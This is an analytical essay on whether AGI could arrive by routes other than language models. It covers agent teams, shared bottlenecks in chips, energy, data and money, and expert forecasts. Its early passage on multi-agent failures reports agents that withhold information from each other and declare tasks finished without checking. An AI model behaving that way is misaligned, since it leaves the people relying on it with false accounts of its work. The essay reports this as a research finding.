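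Experiments confirm that whether a team of LLM agents outperforms a single agent depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse. Errors also spread much further when agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked their work.

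*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, identified 14 kinds of failure in records from several popular systems. Some agents withheld information that others needed, some ignored what another agent had told them, and some declared a task finished without checking it. Human teams do all of these things too, and companies use managers, deadlines and audits to deal with them. It is too early to conclude that AI teams can't learn to deal with them as well, especially as both studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

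A well-run team of agents can also fail because of things outside its control. Ding and Wang give the example of an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding a seller to checking the delivery. If websites and suppliers respond correctly 90% of the time at each step, all six steps succeed only 53% of the time. Extra agents can retry the failed steps, but each retry takes time and sometimes costs money.

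The strongest evidence for this route is the Navier–Stokes result, though a team can check mathematical claims much more easily than business decisions. The largest gap is in the individual agents, which Genewein and colleagues assume already match a person, including in skills LLMs still lack, such as learning a job over several years. A million copies of a model that cannot do this would share the same weakness, though they might get around it by dividing the work differently or inventing a better model.

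## Whether the routes succeed or fail together

Having many routes to general AI makes success likely only if the routes can fail separately. All of them need money and skilled researchers, and nearly all need advanced chips and electricity, but only language models and systems built on them use enormous quantities of human text. So if LLMs stopped improving, the prospects of the other routes would depend largely on why.

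### Three routes and a shared blocker

Suppose that three routes have chances of 50%, 20% and 10% of producing AGI by a certain date. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. If the routes are independent, meaning that whether one succeeds gives no information about the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

Now add a 30% chance of a shared blocker that would stop all three, such as a war that destroys the leading chip factories. To keep each route's overall chance the same, its chance in a world without the blocker has to be higher. Dividing by 0.7 gives about 71%, 29% and 14%. The probability that at least one route succeeds is then

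0.7 × (1 − 0.286 × 0.714 × 0.857) ≈ 0.58

where the three numbers multiplied inside the brackets are the routes' chances of failing without the blocker.

The total falls only from 64% to 58%, because the first route accounts for most of it either way. The possible blocker matters much more once the first route has failed. The chance that one of the other two succeeds is then 28% if the routes are independent, but about 16% if there may be a blocker, because the first route's failure is evidence that the blocker exists.

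| Chance of a shared blocker | At least one route succeeds | Chance of the blocker once the first route has failed | Chance that another route then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 0% | 28% |
| 15% | 61% | 30% | 23% |
| 30% | 58% | 60% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The reason a route failed can matter more than the failure itself. Suppose researchers learn that there is no blocker and that the first route failed because of a fault of its own. In the 30% example, the chance that another route succeeds then rises to 39%, which is higher than it would be if the routes were independent.

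Routes can also compete, so that one does better when another fails. In the extreme case, where no two of the three could both succeed, the chance of at least one success would be 50 + 20 + 10 = 80%. The same three chances can therefore give any total from 50% to 80%. Adding more routes doesn't remove this uncertainty. Ten routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 65% if they are independent, but only 10% if they all succeed or fail together.

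### The shortage of human text

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. If developers keep increasing model size and data in equal proportion, as scaling research in 2022 recommended, quadrupling computation each year requires doubling the data, which means 32 times as much after five years. People don't increase their writing nearly that fast. Images, audio and video may last longer, but people can't produce those fast enough either.

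Models can write training data themselves, but when researchers tried the simplest method, repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output, the models stopped improving and sometimes got worse. A more promising method is AlphaZero's cycle, which uses search to improve the output before training on it. Simulators can also supply training data. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks, which had simple rules but became difficult because other agents kept getting better at them.

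These remedies make up for the shortage of text by using more computing power. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it, if developers can keep adding computation. But relying on these remedies makes LLM developers more dependent on chips and energy, which most other routes also need.

A shortage of text would hardly affect a system that learned by playing against itself, or a brain emulation, which requires brain scans. World models for robots have a different data problem, because they need recordings of actions and their results. The shortage would affect teams of LLM agents and most current neurosymbolic systems indirectly, through the models inside them. Running out of text is therefore the clearest example of a limit that could stop LLMs and leave several other routes open.

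### Chips, energy and money

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading laboratories at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest ran other companies' LLMs, as well as systems that recommend posts and advertisements, generate video, study biology or control robots. Many of these systems also use transformers, so another route could run on the same chips. A start-up would probably have to rent them, though, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of the total, by Epoch AI's estimate.

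The inputs are growing at very different speeds. The table puts figures from that analysis, from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* and from other Epoch AI estimates on a yearly scale. The last two rows cover the same five companies and use estimates that The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reported in July.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | About 4× |
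| Computing power of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | About 3.3× |
| World stock of AI computing power, in 2025 | About 3× |
| New computing power added each quarter, since 2024 | About 2.5× |
| Electrical power of the largest single data centre, since mid-2024 | About 2.3× |
| The five companies' capital spending | About 1.7× |
| Cash from the five companies' operations | About 1.2× |

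Growth in the slower rows will eventually limit growth in the faster ones. OpenAI can quadruple its computing power each year while the world's stock only triples, but its share of that stock has to keep rising. In an Epoch AI illustration, two leading companies start with 20% of the world total, grow a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% of it after five years. If the total really tripled each year, everyone else would still have roughly fifty times as much computing power as at the start, so other routes would be crowded out less than the shares suggest.

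That growth probably cannot last, however. Once the leaders had taken most of the stock, sustaining fourfold growth would require AI spending to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up the whole economy. Even constant spending would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving, so Epoch AI does not predict a sudden stop.

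The same is true of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site in November as Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months for another five years, it would reach about 66 gigawatts. All the AI in the world now draws tens of gigawatts, so the growth has to slow well before then.

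A shortage of chips or power would slow LLMs, large teams of agents, big world models and self-play all at once, so it comes closest to the blocker in the example. Brain-like AGI is the least exposed. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and if Byrnes is right that a human-level system could learn on one gaming graphics card, the hardware already exists in great numbers. By contrast, a method that needed a new kind of hardware, such as the analog or brain-like chips that Genewein and colleagues mention, could make little use of existing chips, and manufacturers would have to build new ones from scratch.

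Cash grows most slowly of all. The five companies' capital spending was on course to overtake the cash from their operations around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reports that Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months, the money left after such spending, had fallen to $1.2 billion from about $26 billion a year earlier.

Borrowing can fill the gap for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026 the programme had attracted nearly $50 billion of debt. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when Anthropic installs more of these chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that debt. Investors wanted 8.5% interest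 on the unprotected $4.5 billion, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies. The case supports that conclusion for the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue had passed $47 billion a year. It also shows how much of the computing boom depends on language models, because the lenders expect to be repaid from what customers pay for Claude.

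### Researchers

People are the one input that every route needs and that can't be manufactured quickly. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented in any scientific field. He expects this growth to offset the tendency for discoveries to get harder. That tendency can be strong. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

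Researchers can move between routes more easily than data or specialised hardware can. LeCun left Meta to work on world models, and Silver left DeepMind to work on learning from experience. In August 2026, Axios reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several top researchers to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Its first project is to improve its own AI architectures. A shortage of researchers would affect every route, but a failure on one route would free people to work on the others.

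### What an LLM plateau would do to the others

The most obvious danger is that investors would give up on AI as a whole. Disappointment with the methods of the day cut funding across the field in the 1970s and again around 1990. In the autumn of 2026, shares tied to AI fell sharply as investors worried about how companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. LLMs solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics in those same months, so investors can lose confidence even when capability hasn't plateaued.

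Other routes currently need much less money than LLMs do. The three companies that raised $1 billion or more in 2026 for world models or learning from experience have about $3 billion in total, if each raised close to the minimum. Analysts expected the large technology companies to spend about $730 billion on AI that year. If nine-tenths of that spending vanished, the remainder would still be over twenty times what the three companies raised. That money might not reach them, though, because frightened investors tend to avoid companies that have no product.

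The chips would also survive a crash. Under Anthropic's financing, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines if Anthropic stopped paying. With many machines on the market at once, they would probably be cheap to rent. Other routes would get cheap computing power for a few years, but the supply would then grow more slowly, because chips age and few people would be building new data centres. On balance, this would help a method that needs only modest computation but hurt one that needs a thousand times more than anyone has used so far.

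A plateau might also free people and attention for other methods. In 2024 Chollet said OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years, because leading laboratories stopped publishing their research and excitement over LLMs drew effort away from everything else. Byrnes says a new method will also struggle to attract users or money until it can do something LLMs cannot. That standard rises as LLMs improve, so a plateau would give a rival time to catch up.

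Alexander expects the delay to be short. He thinks the big laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while extra computation still improves LLMs. If it stopped doing so, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried proposals they already had, after which progress would resume from where it had stopped. He notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which nobody would have to repeat. His argument is persuasive about how fast a laboratory could scale up a method that worked, but it is a much weaker reason to think that one of the existing proposals does work. It also assumes that the laboratories could still pay their bills.

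If language models stopped improving, the leading AI companies might still be able to pay for the search for a new method, because their models could still write software and customers would still want them. But rivals would soon offer models just as good. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, sold by interchangeable suppliers at rapidly falling prices. Without better models to sell, the leading companies would lose their main defence against these price cuts. A plateau would therefore leave them with less money to search for a new method when they had the strongest motive to find one.

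### How other routes use language models

A route other than LLMs can still depend on them in three ways. It can use an LLM as a component, be funded by the money LLMs bring in, or rely on LLMs to do some of the research. Only some of this dependence requires LLMs to keep getting better.

A plateau would not make LLMs less useful as components. A robot that uses one to interpret instructions could still do so. The exception is a team of agents, in which LLMs do most of the reasoning. If the individual agents stop becoming more capable, the team can improve only by being better organised, larger or faster.

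The role of researcher is harder to assess, because most of the public evidence is examples and companies' own statements. Axios reports that Anthropic says Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. In August, however, people still chose the research goals and checked the results. Genewein and colleagues more cautiously describe AI as helping to write code and to plan and analyse experiments. They also list AI-assisted chip design and search programs that find better network designs or training settings, and some automation of this kind is older than ChatGPT.

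LLMs can speed up a project only to a limited extent if they do just part of the work. If they did half of it instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would finish only twice as fast. Experiments add another delay, since even a very fast artificial researcher has to wait for a large training run to end. The gain would be much larger if LLMs could do a researcher's whole job. At the growth rate of effective compute that Genewein and colleagues assume, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after a little more than a year. Sustaining Moore's law required the same increase in the number of researchers over about half a century.

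They add that AI well short of AGI may still speed up the search for its successor. Byrnes doubts this will matter much. He expects LLMs to remain useful research tools like Google or PyTorch, a popular programming library for neural networks. He made that comparison in 2025, and it no longer fits well, because LLMs have solved open problems given to them as prompts, which no programming library has done. But his underlying claim is that LLMs will not invent a new paradigm, and nobody has shown them doing that.

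The effect of an LLM plateau on the other routes would therefore depend heavily on how capable LLMs were when they stopped improving. A plateau in 2022 would have left researchers on every other route without coding agents or automatic proofs, whereas a plateau in 2027 would leave them with both, at falling prices. The link between the routes weakens over time because researchers could keep using what LLMs can already do.

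### The case for pessimism if LLMs fail

Some readers of Byrnes's work object that LLMs are the only reason anyone expects AGI soon. Neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's basic method of learning, if there is a single one. If LLMs showed some intelligence and then stalled, that would not mean researchers were one insight away from AGI. On this view, people who give up on LLMs but keep predicting AGI within a decade no longer have a good reason for the prediction.

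Byrnes replies that his expectation rests on the human brain, which shows that another method exists, and on how fast AI has changed before, and that it never rested on LLMs. LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. A new method could develop even faster, because the data centres and trained engineers are already in place.

He also has to explain why nobody has found this method, when doing so would make them a fortune. He answers that some simple ideas are discovered surprisingly late. People could have put wheels on suitcases long before they did, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave them a clear framework. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved despite a million-dollar prize, but which might have an elegant proof.

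The hypothesis in his example has since been settled suddenly, as his argument allows, but by a mathematician working with language models. The proof comes with 17.4 million lines of code, which gives little support to the idea that hard problems have simple answers. Computer-checkable code is always far longer than the argument it encodes, so the length is only weak evidence against him.

The objection is right that a failure of LLMs would remove the best reason for confidence in an early date. The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but not that it will be built soon. However, the objection gives no reason to think that the other routes will fail.

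The falling cost of computation favours them whatever happens to LLMs. A participant in the same discussion estimated that a person's brain performs the equivalent of very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. Until recently, hardly anyone outside the largest laboratories could afford a training run of that size. One cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the participant expected the price to fall to about $30,000 by 2030. A billion dollars would buy 5,000 such runs at the 2025 price and more than 30,000 at the price expected for 2030.

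Another participant asked why a single lifetime should be the right measure. A child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, from vastly more experience than one person has. If researchers had to repeat much of that search, being able to run a lifetime's worth of learning with little compute would not get them far. But if most of what people can do comes from learning after birth, as Byrnes believes, researchers need only a good enough learning method. They can now test thousands of candidates at full size, though nobody knows how many they would have to try.

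## How forecasters weigh a change of method

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling up today's methods will produce AGI, yet few forecasters conclude that AGI will never come. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought such scaling was unlikely to work. A year later, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The two groups answered different questions, but someone who expects the method to change could consistently give both answers.

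### The AAAI survey

AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the 475 people who took part in the survey, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. They could choose which topics to answer, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose the AGI topic, not of all 475. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other physical agents.

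"Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed it to language models. The word "scaling" also matters, because a respondent who expected AGI to come from an LLM with continual learning and a better memory could still call scaling alone unlikely to succeed.

Respondents also gave no dates. Someone could choose "very unlikely" whether they expected a new method to produce AGI in 2030 or thought machines would never get there. The survey is therefore not evidence of a permanent ceiling. The panel of researchers who wrote the accompanying AAAI report also sees "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance or beyond, in its chapter on physical agents.

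Another result in the same survey shows why a majority of experts can be a poor guide to method. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. The Decoder reported this as over 60% of researchers, but if just over 55% of the 475 respondents answered those questions, it is about a third of all respondents. LLMs have since solved famous open problems without a symbolic core, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The majority view has therefore held up poorly in mathematics, where explicit rules should have helped most.

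### Forecasts about the method itself

Large surveys usually ask researchers when AGI will arrive, not how. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review these surveys in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that they drafted mainly with language models. They sort forecasters into "scaling maximalists", "paradigm shift advocates" and "economic skeptics". The last group mostly doubts that AI will transform the economy quickly, whatever it can do. The paradigm shift advocates' dates for AGI range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, but even they expect the path to it to run through deep learning.

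For an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, while 39.6% chose artificial neural networks and 32.5% chose methods that were still completely unknown. Among people surveyed at a conference on AGI, 46% chose whole-brain emulation, compared with none in the group of highly cited AI researchers.

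Every leading general AI system today is a neural network, so most of those respondents did not choose the approach that has advanced the field most so far. They may still be right about AGI, but a poll about which method will succeed is weak evidence, even if it favours LLMs.

More recent forecasts heavily favour neural networks. Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* The median of 267 answers was 95%. The mean was lower, at 84.8%, because a minority gave deep learning much lower odds. The answer would also be yes if the first AGI came from LeCun's world models or Silver's self-taught agents, so the 95% is not an estimate for LLMs in particular.

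In the play-money market *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, traders bet on whether the best AI system will still be recognisable as a modified version of the LLMs of 2024. They gave this an 80% chance for the start of 2027 and 52% for the start of 2030. Assuming LLMs don't regain the lead once replaced, these figures imply that if LLMs still lead at the start of 2027, there is a 35% chance that another method will replace them by the start of 2030. So few people traded that these prices are very weak evidence.

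### Alexander's arithmetic

Scott Alexander bases his estimate in Astral Codex Ten on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. He therefore does not need to judge any particular method.

Suppose that a paradigm will last *L* years before the next one arrives, and that people ask about it at a random moment in that time. The fraction *u* that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the paradigm is *a* years old, *L* equals *a*/*u*. More than *t* years remain only when *u* is smaller than *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

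P(the next paradigm takes longer than *t* years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. With *a* = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that a successor arrives within three years. The median wait is nine years. Alexander points out that halving the median doesn't give the 25% point, because the distribution has a heavy tail. The tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite.

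He uses the early end of this range to answer people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He notes that people who think LLMs alone will lead to AGI expect it to take about as long, three to five years. This is a fair reply to someone who assumes that a new paradigm must be far off. But the same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years, which he doesn't mention. A critic's forecast of a three-decade delay would be consistent with it.

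The formula also cannot help anyone decide whether AI has a permanent ceiling, because it assumes that a successor will eventually come (*a*/(*a* + *t*) falls towards zero as *t* grows). A reader who gives a 10% chance that none ever will can multiply the formula's chance of a successor by any given date by 0.9. The chance of one within three years then falls only from 25% to 22.5%, so near-term forecasts are almost useless as evidence about whether one will ever come. The chance of waiting more than 27 years, or for ever, rises from 25% to 32.5%.

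### Choosing the last comparable change

The formula's result depends on *a*, and *a* depends on which past advance the next one has to match. Alexander gives results for LLMs and deep learning, and the table adds two other landmarks from his list.

| Last comparable change | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 25% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
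| Transformer and LLM, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 years | About 23 years | About 70 years | About 210 years |

Benjamin Todd defended the short end of the range in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, arguing that new drivers of AI progress had come along every couple of years. He counted advances such as reward training and agent software, which most people would call additions to the LLM rather than replacements for it. If an addition of that size is enough for AGI, the first row is the right one. If AGI needs a neural network with a very different design, it might not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now working on it.

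Recent landmarks also look closer together partly because people remember small recent advances and forget small old ones. Alexander's list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1976, nine years after the perceptron, would have calculated a median wait of nine more years. The actual wait was 34 years, and under the formula the chance of waiting longer than that was about 21%. This shows that waits much longer than the median do happen, though one such gap doesn't refute the formula.

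People may also misjudge how close they are to the next paradigm, because a paradigm's importance becomes clear only later. Few people in 2018 knew that the transformer had started a new era. A successor to the LLM may already exist in an obscure paper, waiting only to be recognized. Alexander assumes something similar when he expects laboratories to quickly try the proposals they already have.

A more serious weakness in Alexander's argument is the assumption that a new paradigm would be the right one. LeCun and Marcus both want a change at least as large as the LLM, but they want different changes, and either could arrive and fall short. If a paradigm of this size has a one-in-three chance of being enough for AGI, the 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years becomes about an 8% chance of a sufficient one. That is still far too high to ignore if AGI might be dangerous, so Alexander's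 practical conclusion holds, but his claim that needing a new paradigm might cause no significant delay is much weaker.

### Odds on missing ideas

Demis Hassabis gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, but he still expects AGI soon. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI safety, quotes him as saying that it is "probably three to five years away". He thinks the missing ideas may include continual learning and better memory, and he expects large pretrained models to be a key part of the final system. He expects a laboratory, possibly his own, to find any missing ideas in the next few years.

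LeCun's dates for human-level AI are not much later. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in 2024 that reaching it "will take several years if not a decade". He added that it could take much longer, but his central estimate is still shorter than the one the median expert gave the Forecasting Research Institute two years later. People who cite LeCun against LLMs and then conclude that AGI is generations away are leaving out his own estimate.

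A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the key method. The commenter counted reward training on top of an LLM as part of that method, and counted full automation of AI research as AGI. Byrnes, who expects LLMs to stall, would give them much lower odds.

The commenter's 65% applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2035, so it doesn't show how likely AGI is if LLMs fail. That also depends on the chance of AGI by then:

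| Chance of AGI before 2035 | LLMs are the key method | Another method gets there | Chance of another method if LLMs do not get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 26% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 31.5% | 76% |

Two people could therefore agree on the 65% and disagree completely about what a failure of LLMs would mean. Another commenter preferred 2030 or 2032 as the cutoff, because by about then growth in computing power would have to slow and easily available text would run out. This commenter would take the failure of LLMs to automate AI research by that date as strong evidence that AI needed a new paradigm.

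Some sceptics give much lower odds. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025 that the chance of AGI within seven years was well under 0.1%, and was at least 95% confident of this. An estimate that low requires near certainty that no route will lead to AGI in that time, with or without LLMs. The transformer was then eight years old, so Alexander's formula gives a 47% chance of a comparable new paradigm within those seven years. To keep the total below 0.1%, such a paradigm must have less than a one in 460 chance of leading to AGI in time. The sceptic argued mostly from the faults of LLMs, and those arguments cannot justify such low odds for methods that nobody has tried.

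The same sceptic said that if an LLM could follow a prompt to read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs, that would count as a novel idea. A year later, OpenAI's model produced hundreds of new results, mostly from single prompts. The sceptic can still point out that the model needs more examples to learn than a person does, and the original post's definition of AGI included learning from as few examples as a person. But the model's results are a good reason to doubt the 0.1%.

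Low odds can also come from obstacles that have little to do with method. The 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gave a 60% chance that researchers would develop the necessary algorithms in time. It reached a total below 1% by multiplying this by ten other factors, many of them about hardware, wars and politics. Those ten must multiply to less than 1.7%, an average of about two-thirds each. If each were 80%, the total would be over 6%. The headline therefore doesn't support the claim that AI lacks the right ideas, since the essay rated their discovery more likely than not.

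### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can be built by any method, but it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI comes this century. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by the same dates. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with 2047 as the middle date if it comes.

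The remaining 20% is the closest these forecasts come to a probability of a permanent ceiling, but it is only an upper limit because it also covers AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that costs too much, and wars or bans that stop the work. The question also counts AGI only if more than half of the panel agrees that it exists, so the 20% could include doubt that the panel would agree even if AGI were built.

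The institute has had trouble with questions of this kind before. An earlier question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. After a critic raised this in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, the institute agreed to explain that the answers concerned only the best match. The critic also doubted that they were probabilities at all, since expecting 30% of a panel to choose an answer isn't the same as giving it a 30% chance of being right.

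Forecast dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers surveyed in 2023 dated machines that outperform people at every task to 2047, but the full automation of labour to 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. The panel's threshold is also a poor guide to the singularity, since a system that automated AI research would still miss it if it were only mediocre at accounting.

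### The forecasters' record

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but they were still often far too low.

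| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
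| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A success in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but people who spread their expectations over fifteen years were clearly not expecting it in the first year.

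The 2026 panel's forecasts quickly became outdated. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel also gave its dates for AGI months before the autumn's mathematics results, so its median of 2050 is already out of date as a summary of expert opinion.

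Todd's scores are strong evidence against confident predictions that LLMs were about to stall. They are weaker evidence that forecasters will go on being too cautious, because many of the misses share one cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so one wrong guess made several forecasts too cautious. The evidence is also weaker because he chose which forecasts to examine, and because he and most others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

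People have also been far too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, expected AI to take over radiologists' work within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in older predictions, which tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were made. The panel's medians of 2047 and 2050 fall within that range, at 21 and 24 years after the survey. This pattern gives some reason to suspect that forecasters who choose such dates partly mean "not soon, but in my lifetime", though the data are limited and a 2022 survey with a median of 2060 does not fit.

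None of these scores tests a forecast about a change of method. The benchmarks and revenues measure how fast LLM systems improved, and nobody has a track record of predicting when a new paradigm will arrive. Todd's table is a reason to think it more likely that LLMs will go further than critics expect, but it doesn't help estimate how long a new paradigm would take to arrive if they stalled.

Under the most aggressive current forecast, that wait would depend on AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. They changed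 their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up.

METR's estimate is weak evidence for moving a forecast by more than a year, because METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in their modelling. If they are right, though, Alexander's formula gives too long a wait for a new paradigm, because it measures the wait in years of human research. Doubling the pace of all research would cut the median wait from nine years to four and a half. Byrnes would object that speeding up work on LLMs does not speed up progress towards their replacement. METR's estimate does not separate the two, so it cannot settle the question.

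## Limits that would hold for every route

To keep AI from ever far surpassing people, an obstacle would have to be permanent, block every route, and take effect early enough. No known argument shows that such an obstacle exists. The limits set by logic and physics are permanent and apply to every machine, but they seem to leave a lot of room above human level. Arguments that put the limit at or below human level rest on disputed premises, and some cover only certain routes. Rising research costs and scarce hardware can slow every route, but slow progress can still add up to a large advance.

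The table applies the three tests to the main candidates. For the arguments about Gödel's theorem, complex systems and learning from examples, it shows what would follow if each were sound.

| Possible limit | Every route? | Permanent? | Near human level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that no program can solve | Yes | Yes | No sign of it; people can't solve them all either |
| Problems that take exponentially long | Yes | Yes, if standard conjectures hold | Unlikely, because good approximations often exist |
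| Energy, heat and the speed of light | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Gödel's theorem, if human insight escapes it | Only routes that use ordinary computation | Yes | Yes |
| Complex systems that mathematics cannot model | Only routes that use ordinary computation | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty of learning human behaviour from examples | Only routes that learn this way | Yes, if standard conjectures hold | Yes |
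| Discoveries that get harder to make | Yes | Perhaps, but progress can continue | Unknown |
| Chips that stop improving | Routes that need much more computation | Unknown | Unknown |
| No good test of superhuman ability | Most | Unknown | Possibly just above it |
| Laws and treaties | Only if they cover every route | Only while governments enforce them | Wherever governments set it |

### Infinite growth and large gains

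Many objections to the singularity apply only to runaway growth. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six of them in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points out that Walsh denies only that runaway growth must follow, not that AI will become superhuman.

Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI capability cannot become infinite by a definite date unless the "generation time", the time it takes one AI system to produce the next, falls rapidly towards zero. It probably cannot fall that far, because experiments and chip production take time.

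A minimum generation time can rule out infinite growth in a finite time and still allow enormous gains. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes 26 weeks, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into a year. If no generation can take less than a week, only six finish in the first year, so capability rises 64-fold. Another 52 finish in the second year, which brings the total gain to a factor of about 3 × 10^17. Sceptics can reasonably doubt that every generation would double capability, but that objection is separate from the limit on generation time.

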